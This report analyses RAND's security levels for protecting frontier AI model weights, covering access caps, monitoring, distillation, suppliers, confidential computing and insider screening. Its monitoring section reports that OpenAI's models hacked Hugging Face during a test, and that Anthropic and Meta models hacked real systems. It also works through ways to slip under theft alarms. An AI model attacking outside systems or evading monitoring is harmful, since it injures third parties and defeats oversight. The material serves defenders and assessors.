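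Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses in its controls. Most large organisations probably have some, and the disclosure is helpful. But RAND treats a bypass of the approval process for security-related code as a critical failure, so an assessor should ask to see the list of exceptions before accepting the control as met.

More recently, Anthropic has tested what much stricter isolation would involve. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the plan as a very small simulation of isolated networks, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 the company postponed part of the project to September and moved the staff to more general security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

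Anthropic was somewhat further along by October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports in an update of 19 October 2026 that the company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much the environments would reduce productivity. The company had also listed the controls it would need, had begun using them, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

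The update gives no figures for the lost productivity, which is what other developers would most like to know. Anthropic also didn't focus on the matching physical controls, so the prototype is better evidence about how researchers can work on an isolated network than about whether they could carry the weights out of the building. The company aims to make broader improvements to its defences by July 2027.

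### How many people should have access

One of the main disagreements among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights can't be secure unless developers cut that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The argument for a very small group is mainly about probability, since an attacker can bribe, threaten or trick anyone with access. As an illustration, suppose each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of betraying the company or losing control of their account.

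| People with access | Chance that an attacker gets at least one | Chance that an attacker gets at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 500 | 92% | 71% |

If one person can take the weights alone, cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 30 reduces the risk of theft from near certainty to about one in seven. A smaller group is also easier to screen, and unusual behaviour is easier to notice because it is easier to learn what each member normally does.

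The table also supports two-person approval. If taking the weights requires two corrupt people, a group of 100 carries about the same risk as a group of 20 in which one is enough. Reliable two-person approval might therefore reduce the risk about as much as removing 80 people's access. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because an honest colleague may approve a bad request without reading it, and an attacker who has found a way into one account may use the same method on another.

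Critics of the low tens can also cite Thiergart, who argues that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, because they have to keep innovating at a competitive pace. Her view deserves some credence because she wants developers to reach SL5 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But she was talking about restricting information in general. A researcher who can't read the weights can still discuss ideas with colleagues and use the model, so restricting the weights alone should reduce productivity much less.

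RAND's caps are a compromise between the two positions. Only the cap on people who can copy the weights is in the low tens, at 20. Up to 50 people may work in the isolated room and up to 100 in the output-limited environment. RAND sets no number for the reviewed functions but restricts them to people with a concrete need. It argues that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, since people can keep working with the model after losing the ability to copy it.

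The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own. Twenty people who can each copy the weights to a laptop are probably a greater risk than 200 who can only use well-reviewed functions. The caps are also the same for companies of every size. At the invented developer, with 300 staff, a cap of 100 would let a third of the workforce run any code on the weights, so the developer should probably set a lower one. A company with several thousand researchers might find the same cap too restrictive, and would have a much stronger reason to pay for interfaces that most of them could use.

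## Logging, monitoring and detection: requirements and common gaps

Access rules reduce the number of people who can take the weights, but some people and programs still need access, and an attacker may find a way around the rules. A developer must therefore also notice a theft while there is still time to stop it. This involves four activities, and a developer can do the first without the other three.

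| Activity | What the developer does | What an assessor can check | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Saves who did what, and when | Whether a test read of the weights appears in the log | The backup program's reads leave no entry |
| Reviewing | Has people look through the records | Notes from recent reviews, including any questions they raised | Nobody opens the log until something has gone wrong |
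| Detecting | Recognises that something is wrong | How long a test copy runs before an alarm goes off | Alarms cover logins but not outgoing data |
| Responding | Stops the transfer or closes the account | How long it takes someone to act on the alarm | The person on call has no authority to shut anything down |

Reading logs after a theft is less useful for weights than for most other secrets. A company can change stolen passwords, but it can't change the weights in a copy that someone else holds. Most of the value of monitoring therefore depends on how quickly it detects a theft.

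### What each level requires

At SL1, RAND asks developers to log each access to the weights, or to the storage that holds them, with the account and the time. The security team, which may be one person, should be able to detect and contain a rudimentary breach and then review the logs. But SL1 doesn't require anyone to read the access log regularly. An entry with only an account and a time also doesn't show how much data left the server, so loading the model for a test and copying it to another machine may leave identical entries.

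SL2 extends the log to all sensitive interactions, including changes to code or settings that affect the security of the weights. The developer must keep these records in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them. Otherwise, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could copy the weights and then delete the evidence. A log on the main server won't show what happens to a copy elsewhere, so SL2's controls on stray copies fill that gap. SL2 is also the first level that requires a qualified team to be on call day and night, though the developer may hire an outside team.

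Starting at SL3, staff regularly review a sample of sensitive interactions, chosen at random or by a more selective method. If they check 2 percent at random, a theft that takes a single interaction has a 2 percent chance of being in the sample. If the theft takes 100 interactions, the chance that at least one is in the sample rises to about 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100). Random checks therefore work much better when output limits force a thief to use many interactions, although the reviewer still has to recognise the theft.

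At SL3, software also looks for anomalies, such as a sharp rise in outgoing data, unusually long connections, or large amounts of unreadable model output. Unreadable output matters because an attacker with access to the weights could try to send them out disguised as the model's answers.

Another SL3 control checks for tampering with the software that protects the weights. The developer keeps a secured, read-only master copy of all this software, which RAND calls a gold image, and frequently compares it with the software in use. A mismatch may be a harmless mistake, but RAND wants the developer to correct it either way. RAND doesn't define "frequently", and long intervals between checks could let a brief change go unnoticed. Copying 1 terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes about two hours. If an attacker altered the software only for that long, a single daily check at a random time would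 miss the change about 91 percent of the time. An hourly check would always fall within that period. Neither check would help against an insider who misused the software without changing it.

SL3 also includes decoys, known as honeypots. For example, the developer might put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to use, and set an alarm for when anyone opens the copy. Many of RAND's experts thought honeypots were ineffective. RAND doesn't give their reasons, but an insider who knows where the real weights are has no need to open the fake ones, and a skilled outsider may suspect a trap. However, decoys are cheap and should produce few false alarms if the developer's own backup and search tools are set to ignore them. A developer without decoys has a much better case for an exception than one that never reviews its logs.

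At SL4, the developer has to protect the logs with hardware. RAND suggests using data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, to send the logs to an isolated network. Someone who controlled the main system then couldn't change old entries, but they might still be able to block new entries or send false ones. The developer should therefore also have an alarm for when entries stop arriving.

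RAND also counts SL4's 24-hour wait on interface changes as monitoring, but the wait only helps if someone reviews the changes during it. If nobody does this at weekends, an attacker with two employees' accounts could propose a change on Friday evening and approve it on Saturday evening.

SL3 software looks for behaviour that seems unusual. The largest change at SL4 is that every communication has to match one of a small set of known behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. Once staff understand the new behaviour, they either add it to the permitted set or treat it as a breach. This is practical for the protected setup that holds the weights, because it has few connections and each does something simple. RAND accepts that the approach may not be feasible for all of a company's systems.

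The permitted set can become too broad, though. Staff add to it whenever unexpected activity turns out to be harmless, and after a year of busy research it may allow almost anything. An assessor should ask what staff have added, who approved it, and whether anyone removes old entries.

SL5 has no monitoring entries of its own. It keeps those from the lower levels and adds much stricter isolation.

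### Copying time against detection time

The faster data can leave, the less time a developer has to notice and stop a theft. The table is based on a 1-terabyte model, and the last column uses RAND's cautious assumption that a tenth of the file may be enough for a thief.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
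| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 3.5 gigabytes a year, as on RAND's example server for SL3 | About 285 years | 28.5 years |

A weekly log review is almost useless at the first two speeds. A thief who started just after one review would have seven days until the next, enough time at 10 megabytes a second to copy the whole file six times. On the output-limited server, a weekly review could be adequate, because only about 67 megabytes could leave in a week, less than a ten-thousandth of the file.

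A developer can also use its own response time to calculate a maximum transfer speed. To keep a thief from getting 100 gigabytes, the speed has to stay below 100 gigabytes divided by the longest time the developer might take to stop the transfer.

| Longest time to stop a transfer | Speed must stay below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.3 gigabits a second |
| 12 hours | 2.3 megabytes a second |
| 7 days | 165 kilobytes a second |

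The developer should leave a wide margin, because at these speeds almost all of the 100 gigabytes would be out before anyone acted. It also has to count the time from the start of the theft, not from the alarm. If the software takes a day to raise an alarm, the defence is slow even if the team responds to every alarm within ten minutes.

A thief can try to avoid raising an alarm by copying the weights slowly. Suppose a developer's servers normally send out 500 gigabytes a day, and an alarm goes off when traffic rises by 10 percent. A thief who adds only 5 percent would take 25 gigabytes a day, or 100 gigabytes in four days. To catch this, the developer needs to track the total sent to each destination over weeks or months, as well as sudden jumps. It should also separately monitor the servers that hold the weights, because an extra 25 gigabytes is much easier to spot there than in the whole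 company's traffic.

Automatic responses can save time. Anthropic's 2025 account of its security describes systems that can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone may be taking the weights. A block that takes effect within seconds would work even if the weights were leaving at 1 gigabit per second. But a false alarm could cut off paying customers or stop a long training run, which gives the developer a reason to make the alarm less sensitive. Automatic blocking is easier to justify on connections that rarely carry large transfers.

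An assessor can test a developer's logging, monitoring and detection with a harmless file the same size as the weights. Someone with normal research access tries to send the file out without warning the security team, preferably late on a Saturday night. The assessor records how much of it gets out before a person or an automated control stops the transfer.

### How long discovery took in the 2026 incidents

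OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Nobody stole any weights, but the incident is one of the few at a leading AI company with a detailed public timeline. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), from Fortune (2026), and from blogger Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

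| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About a month before 27 June | An internal OpenAI team notices early signs of the behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff investigate but decide not to stop the test |
| 9 to 13 July | The models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies its models' activity and starts revoking credentials |
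| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff looked into it the same day. But the company didn't begin revoking credentials until 22 days later, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began and six days after it ended. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

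The staff's decision to let the test continue may have been understandable, because suspicious activity is expected in a test of hacking skills and an alert is easy to explain as part of the exercise. For the same reason, "we investigated every alert" is weak evidence of good monitoring. The assessor should also ask what happened after each investigation, and whether the company had decided in advance which alerts would stop a test. If stopping is the default, a tired engineer doesn't have to justify an expensive interruption in the middle of the night, because the burden is on whoever wants to continue.

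Taking ten days to detect a theft of weights over an ordinary connection would be far too slow. At 10 megabytes a second, more than 8 terabytes could leave in that time, compared with 96 megabytes from the output-limited server. OpenAI might notice someone copying its weights sooner, though, because it may monitor its weight storage much more closely than a test environment, and a huge outgoing transfer may be easier to recognise than the activity of a model that has been told to hack.

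Axios also reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during tests. These incidents weren't thefts of weights either. The announcements can't be used to compare how quickly the three companies detect problems, because a company may disclose an incident long after discovering it.

### How many alerts a team can examine

More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms. If the software checks 20,000 interactions a day and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them, staff have 100 false alerts to examine every day. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, or 175 hours a week. This would occupy more than four people working 40-hour weeks, almost half of the hypothetical developer's nine-person security team.

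Attempted thefts are also very rare compared with false alarms. If someone tries to steal the weights once a year, staff will examine about 36,500 false alarms for at most one real alert. After thousands of false alarms, they will probably dismiss alerts more quickly, and they may start closing them without looking properly. An assessor can check for this by comparing the number of alerts with the hours available to examine them. A two-person team that closes 100 alerts a day alongside other duties is probably not investigating most of them.

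A developer can reduce false alarms by raising an alert only when two separate warning signs appear together, such as an unusual login time and an unusual amount of outgoing data. If each sign wrongly flags 0.5 percent of interactions, and the two are independent, false alarms fall from 100 a day to one every two days. But the developer will also miss more thefts. If each sign would catch 90 percent of thefts, requiring both would catch only 81 percent. The signs may not be independent, since a researcher working late on a large experiment could easily trigger both.

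Reducing the number of interactions avoids that tradeoff. If most researchers use reviewed functions and only 2,000 interactions a day need checking, the same software produces ten false alarms and misses no more thefts than before. RAND makes a similar point about the simplified devices it recommends at SL4, which create less noise, so the security team can investigate unexpected behaviour more aggressively. Tighter access control may therefore improve monitoring more than buying additional software would.

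The false alarm rate doesn't measure how many thefts the detection software would miss. Software that never raises an alert has no false alarms, but it misses every theft. An assessor should ask for both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The developer can estimate the miss rate only by staging thefts and counting how many the software catches.

### AI agents as account holders

RAND's lists are mostly written for accounts used by employees or customers. Since 2024, developers have started to use many AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running code and using other software. An agent may read files, change code and start experiments, often with the permissions of the employee who launched it. SL2's rule on tracking what programs can access covers agents, but several other controls make less sense for an agent than for a person.

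At SL3, developers tell employees that their interactions with the weights are monitored, because this may deter them. An employee who steals weights could lose their job or go to prison, but an AI agent could not. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 are also numbers of people. If each of 50 researchers runs ten agents, 550 account holders could be working with the weights, but a list of authorised people would include only the 50 researchers.

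Agents can also produce far more records than people do. The models that attacked Hugging Face took 17,600 actions, according to Fortune, almost as many as the 20,000 daily interactions in the example above. Hugging Face said that agents increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, though, which could help defenders. An employee would very rarely try hundreds of forbidden actions in an hour, so a rule that pauses any agent after a set number of refused requests could catch some problems early.

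The log is usually the first thing to fix. If an agent works under an employee's account, the log shows the employee's name for both, so nobody can tell which of them read the weights. SL1 already bans people from sharing accounts. Applying the same rule to agents would mean giving each one its own account, permissions that expire when its task ends, and a named employee responsible for it. An assessor can check this by picking a few log entries and asking the developer to identify the agent, task and employee behind each.

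SL4's approach of raising an alert on anything outside known behaviour suits agents with narrow tasks. An agent that only checks the formatting of code doesn't need to open the weight storage, and pausing it is much less disruptive than locking out a researcher. A general research agent is harder to monitor this way because its job is to try new things. Giving such an agent access only to reviewed functions or an output-limited server would be safer, because the developer wouldn't have to rely on spotting a bad action among thousands of reasonable ones.

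Developers may also use AI to examine alerts, which could make 100 or even 1,000 a day manageable. But if the same model does the work and checks it, it may miss the same problems in both roles. An agent that can edit the logs or switch off an alarm creates the same gap as an administrator with those permissions. The developer should keep the logs where the agents can't change them, and have people examine a sample of the alerts that the AI dismissed.

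### Monitoring for distillation

Some SL3 monitoring covers customers' questions to the model, partly to detect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions. A competitor can also distill a model without permission by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers.

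Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and using Claude to grade answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
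| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and tool use |

These figures are Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2026) presents the accusations as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. But it competes with all three and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its account is better evidence of how such campaigns look to the developer than of exactly who ran them or how much they gained.

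The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent very similar prompts about the same narrow skills. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. RAND had already asked SL3 developers in 2024 to look for anomalies across all users as well as within each account.

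Suspending accounts is not enough to stop distillation. Anthropic describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it has built software to recognise the patterns, made it harder to set up the types of account that the networks most often abused, and shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also says it detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, although that campaign was still the largest of the three by Anthropic's count.

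Distillation monitoring protects a model's capabilities rather than its weight files. A competitor that distills a model never opens the weight file. Unlike a thief who has the file, it must pay for training, and the resulting model has different weights and may be worse than the original. RAND still treats distillation as a way of stealing a model because the distilled model may be able to do many of the same things.

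Limits on outgoing data can't prevent distillation either, because the answers are the developer's product. At 500 tokens each and about four bytes per token, 16 million answers come to only 32 gigabytes of text. Spread over 24,000 accounts, that amount probably wouldn't trigger an alarm designed to catch a 1-terabyte transfer.

An assessor should therefore examine monitoring for distillation separately from monitoring of who reads the stored weights. A developer could be excellent at one and poor at the other, and at SL3 a weakness in either would be a gap.

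The same networks of accounts could also help someone steal the weights themselves. RAND suggests that SL3 developers limit how fast each account can receive answers, and says that even at 100 tokens a second, getting all the weights out would probably take months. That is about 400 bytes a second for one account, but 24,000 accounts could together receive 9.6 megabytes a second. If an attacker had already found a way to hide the weights in the model's answers, those accounts could collect 1 terabyte in about 29 hours. To stop this, the developer would have to limit or monitor the total output across all accounts, and notice that the answers no longer looked like text.

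## Software, suppliers, hardware, buildings and staff: requirements and common gaps

Access rules and monitoring tools depend on other companies' software, machines the developer may rent, and buildings contractors can enter. An attacker who controls any of these may be able to get around both the access rules and the monitoring. For example, a criminal gang that took over the supplier of a backup program could hide code in the next update and read the weights on every server where the program runs. The gang wouldn't need an employee's password or a second person's approval, and the log might show only a routine backup.

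Half of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve running unauthorised code, getting into buildings or devices, attacking suppliers, or recruiting people. The table gives the main requirements in these areas from SL2 to SL4.

| Area | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Frequent updates | Very frequent updates and a list of all installed software | Only approved applications, with verified records of how they were built |
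| Suppliers | The security team reviews each new one | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer | As SL3 |
| Machines | Servers from a standard cloud provider are enough | No sharing with other organisations or less secure applications | A separate room and confidential computing |
| Buildings | Guards, cameras, alarms and a visitor log | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route to the servers, and regular sweeps | No one or two people can reach the servers without further approval |
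| Staff | Training and practice attacks | Background checks for all, and screening every six months for people with access | Programmes modelled on those for classified information and nuclear weapons |

### Software updates

When a company releases a security update, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then easier to attack. RAND's deadlines for installing updates therefore get shorter up to SL3. To see how much difference the shorter deadlines make, suppose a critical update comes out every 30 days and staff always install it on the last permitted day.

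| Level | Deadline for staff devices | Share of time exposed | Deadline for production systems | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 14 days | 47% | A month, if updating is difficult or risky | 100% |
| SL2 | 7 days | 23% | 21 days | 70% |
| SL3 | 2 days | 7% | 7 days | 23% |

The update deadlines for SL2 and SL3 are only examples, but from SL2 upward the developer must also block access for any device that falls behind on updates. An assessor can test this by leaving a laptop without updates and then trying to log in from it.

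The usual gap is equipment that nobody remembers to update. From SL2, the update rule also covers firmware, the software built into hardware such as network cards. At SL3, RAND extends its security checks to everything on the network, including printers and thermostats. Comparing the devices on the network with those in the update system will usually reveal any that the system is missing. Old flaws can stay useful to attackers for years. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws that first became known between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly earned $5.9 million.

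Installing updates quickly doesn't protect against zero-days, because no patch exists yet. OpenAI's models used zero-days against Hugging Face, so a company could have met every update deadline in the table and still been vulnerable to the same attack.

### Suppliers and borrowed code

A developer that installs updates within two days will install a malicious one just as quickly. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, hackers hid their code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. RAND's two-day example applies only to critical security updates, so the developer can take longer to check the rest.

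SL3 also requires the developer to confirm that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material is about as secure as the developer itself. RAND says the security team should consider even the air conditioning. A developer may have examined its cloud provider thoroughly but forgotten the small firm that maintains the door locks. It can find forgotten suppliers by comparing the list of companies it has reviewed with its payment records and its records of outside logins.

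Many AI developers download models, data and code from Hugging Face, so the recent attack on the company was a supplier breach. Public accounts describe an intrusion into Hugging Face but don't establish that the models reached other companies through it. Still, any developer that had downloaded code from the company around that time had reason to check whether someone had altered it. The software inventory required at SL3 would help staff find the affected machines, provided it also covers code that researchers download themselves.

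At SL4, only approved applications may run on devices with access, and all software must meet Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for verifying where and how software was built. This makes it harder to replace a genuine program with a fake one, but it doesn't show that the original code was safe. A program can meet SLSA while relying on packages that don't, so RAND wants the developer to verify all of those packages separately.

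RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. If a platform uses 200 packages and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.999^200). In December 2022, attackers compromised a dependency of PyTorch, one of the most widely used platforms.

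Developers can secure an existing machine-learning platform or build their own, but RAND says either would take a very significant effort. Building a small program that only runs a finished model may be more realistic than replacing everything researchers use. RAND also lets developers approve an application without a thorough review if there is an important business need, a loophole almost any AI company could claim for its main machine-learning platform. If a company does so, the assessor should record the platform as a gap unless other controls limit what a compromised package could do.

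SL4 requires audits of the source code in all hardware used on devices, and in 2024 RAND singled out network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. Developers can't simply avoid GPUs, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Thiergart argues that there isn't time to move the supply chain to the United States before AI companies need SL5, so they'll need other controls to make up for parts they can't fully trust.

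### Shared and rented machines

Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on the same machine. SL3 rules this out for the weights and for anything critical to their security, such as encryption keys. A developer that uses a cloud provider must also reserve its network there for sensitive data.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack on a GPU that the attacker shared with someone running a language model. The researchers read model weights from the GPU's memory and used them to identify the model's family, even when the model had been fine-tuned. They left whether an attacker could recover a working model to future research. Still, the attack exposed another customer's weights, which is a good reason to take the SL3 rule seriously.

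A developer may rent dedicated machines for its main model but keep decryption keys or backups on shared ones. The hypothetical developer described earlier rents cloud servers, which SL2 allows. To reach SL3, it would have to find out which machines hold the weights and keys, and whether other customers can use those machines. A contract for "dedicated service" isn't enough to show this, because the term may refer only to a separate account or network.

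SL4 goes further by requiring at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. Staff must also remove or disable parts the machines don't need, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised one might.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or moving between machines. To run the model, a server has to decrypt them, and someone who controls the server's operating system may then be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected area that the rest of the server can't read. The developer can also request an attestation, a signed report of the software running in that area, before giving that software access to the weights.

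RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected area of the hardware, was an important next step, but the technology for GPUs was still immature in 2024. RAND therefore included it at SL4 "when available" and set conditions for its use. The key that decrypts the weights must be created in the protected area and never leave it. Only audited code may run there, and it may output only the model's answers. The hardware must also resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do in 2024.

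The slowdown from confidential computing is now much less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with confidential computing on and off, on the same server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Work | Loss of speed with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Answering users, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
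| Answering users, with poorly configured software | 30–40% |
| Training | 10–13% |

A 10 to 13 percent loss of speed would lengthen a 90-day training run to between 100 and 103 days. The slowdown could be greater for the largest models, because developers train them on many servers and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protected area was secure. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* similarly claims up to 98 percent of normal performance.

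A developer that claims SL4 can therefore no longer justify a lack of confidential computing by saying that it is unavailable or too slow for serving customers. Using it for research is harder because it disables some tools that engineers use to see why a program is slow, as these could leak protected data. Engineers may be tempted to switch the protection off while they work and forget to switch it back on. The assessor should check the setting on every GPU that handles the weights, including those used for research.

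### Whether the hardware resists physical attack

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that works against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard, and must also take control of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes.

The equipment costs less than $1,000, which is within the budget of an OC1 amateur. Most amateurs couldn't get into the data centre or take over the server, but a dishonest technician might manage both. The researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them run work on a GPU outside the protected area while the attestation still looked valid. A developer that trusted the attestation might send its weights to the attacker.

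AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says it doesn't plan to fix the problem because its product isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says NVIDIA's GPU protection also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe its memory.

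It is unclear how much an attacker could read that way, because published papers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that they do, but could not test the feature because no cloud provider offered it yet. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Blackwell only controls which programs can read the memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted, and argues that encrypting them would slow the GPU too much. Until NVIDIA or an independent test settles the question, it would be safer to assume that the memory isn't encrypted.

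NVIDIA says its newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It extends confidential computing across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, which should help developers protect models too large for a single server. But protecting more chips from other software doesn't make any of them harder to tamper with physically. A developer would need separate evidence of resistance to tampering to be credited with meeting RAND's condition on physical attacks.

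Guards and locked rooms can partly make up for this weakness if the developer controls the building. On rented machines, the cloud provider's staff have physical access, so the developer depends on how well the provider vets and watches them. In either case, confidential computing and the guards may not count as two independent security layers, because someone who gets past the guards could use that access to defeat the hardware protection as well.

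Some AI chips don't support confidential computing. A design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both chips with built-in support and chips without it, which are instead connected to a protected area in the server's main processor. An assessor needs to know which approach a developer uses, because the weights may be more exposed on a chip without built-in support.

### Buildings and devices

At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. The developer or a high-end security firm must run these, rather than the building's owner, who may have other tenants and different priorities. Guards search for intruders often, for instance every hour, and staff search thoroughly for unauthorised devices about once a month.

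With monthly searches, a hidden device planted at a random time would stay in place for about 15 days on average. The weekly inspections at SL5 would reduce that to three and a half days. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. If such a cable gave access to the weights and could send out 10 megabytes a second, the attacker could copy a 1-terabyte file almost 13 times in 15 days. Searches therefore can't replace measures that stop the device from working, such as blocking USB devices the company hasn't approved.

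Attackers can also exploit security equipment. In 2021, hackers got into 150,000 cameras run by the security company Verkada, including some in Tesla factories and jails. A hacked camera can show an attacker when guards change shifts or what an employee types. Developers often buy cameras and door systems through the office manager, so the security team may never have reviewed them.

The physical break-ins that RAND cites come mostly from other industries, and many are more than ten years old. They are good evidence that the methods work, but little evidence of how often anyone tries them on AI companies. TEE.fail gives more recent evidence of what an attacker could gain from a few minutes beside a server. The best evidence about a particular building comes from the physical tests that SL3 requires. Testers could try to enter without permission, leave a harmless device, and record how long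 it takes someone to find it.

### Screening and insider programmes

SL2 requires the developer to train its staff and test them with fake phishing messages, but not to check their backgrounds. SL3 requires background checks for all employees. People with access to the weights or other sensitive systems also go through extensive screening every six months, because someone who was trustworthy when hired may later run into debt or receive threats. A common gap is checking people only once. Contractors may not be checked at all if the policy mentions only employees.

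In a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google the year before. Thiergart mentioned the case only briefly and didn't explain how the engineer took them or which controls failed. The documents weren't model weights, but Google has a strong reputation for security, so the case is a reason to doubt that reputation alone protects a company from its own staff. It doesn't show how common such thefts are, since companies may never discover them or may deal with them privately.

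Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs before an insider is caught. RAND cites a study of US Department of Defense cases between 1985 and 2017 in which employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of them, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though the study leaves out insiders who were never caught. The finding is a good reason to make reporting easy, but reports alone would probably miss many insiders.

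Even thorough screening can miss an insider for years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade. Screening also flags innocent people. If a developer screens 100 people twice a year and wrongly flags 2 percent each time, it will flag about four innocent people a year. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming an insider each year, as in the earlier example, there will be about one insider every two years. The developer would then investigate about eight innocent people for each real insider, even if the screening never missed one. The developer needs a fair way to resolve these cases, or staff may hide problems they would otherwise have reported.

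SL4 calls for two personnel security programmes. One covers everyone with access to the company's internal network or code, and follows US government rules for people who handle classified information. A stricter programme covers people with direct access to the weights and is modelled on the one for staff who work with US nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests. It says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but some forms seem to deter it.

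Thiergart thinks government security clearances take too long for the AI industry. She also says that many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens and can't be replaced. RAND asks for programmes comparable to the government's, so a developer could design its own faster process. Citizenship would also be a poor substitute for screening. Robert Hanssen, a US citizen and FBI agent who became one of the most damaging spies in the bureau's history, said he spied for money.

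An insider programme run entirely by managers who can't investigate their own superiors or shareholders would also overlook threats from those groups. At SL4, staff must know how to report suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official to someone outside the company, such as the FBI. The developer must also vet its investors, because an investor could push it into a partnership that gives an outsider access.

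### The security team

The security team has to do most of this work, and a company can easily overstate the team's size. RAND's figure for SL4 is about 100 people, which a company might reach by counting IT support staff or researchers who study whether the model gives harmful answers. The assessor should ask what each person does and how much of their time goes to protecting the company's systems.

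An SL3 team also needs at least one person who has worked directly on attacks by capable states, either carrying them out or defending against them. An SL4 team needs at least ten such people, as well as specialists who can find important zero-days themselves. Few people have this background, so a developer may fill the 100 posts long before it has the required skills.

The SL4 team must also have the power to veto decisions about products, networks and working conditions that could weaken security, even when those decisions are commercially important. A written policy is weak evidence of this power. An assessor would learn more by asking about the last few times the team objected to a launch or a new research tool, and what the company did next. If the team has never blocked anything, the assessor should find out whether it had no reason to or expected to be overruled.

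## Which levels developers aim for, and where they are thought to stand

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 security for any model that could automate the work of the company's own AI researchers. xAI says it can already stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. Thiergart, an outsider, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. The table separates targets, developers' claims about their present security, and outside estimates, because a developer can have an ambitious target and poor security, or good security that it has never described in public.

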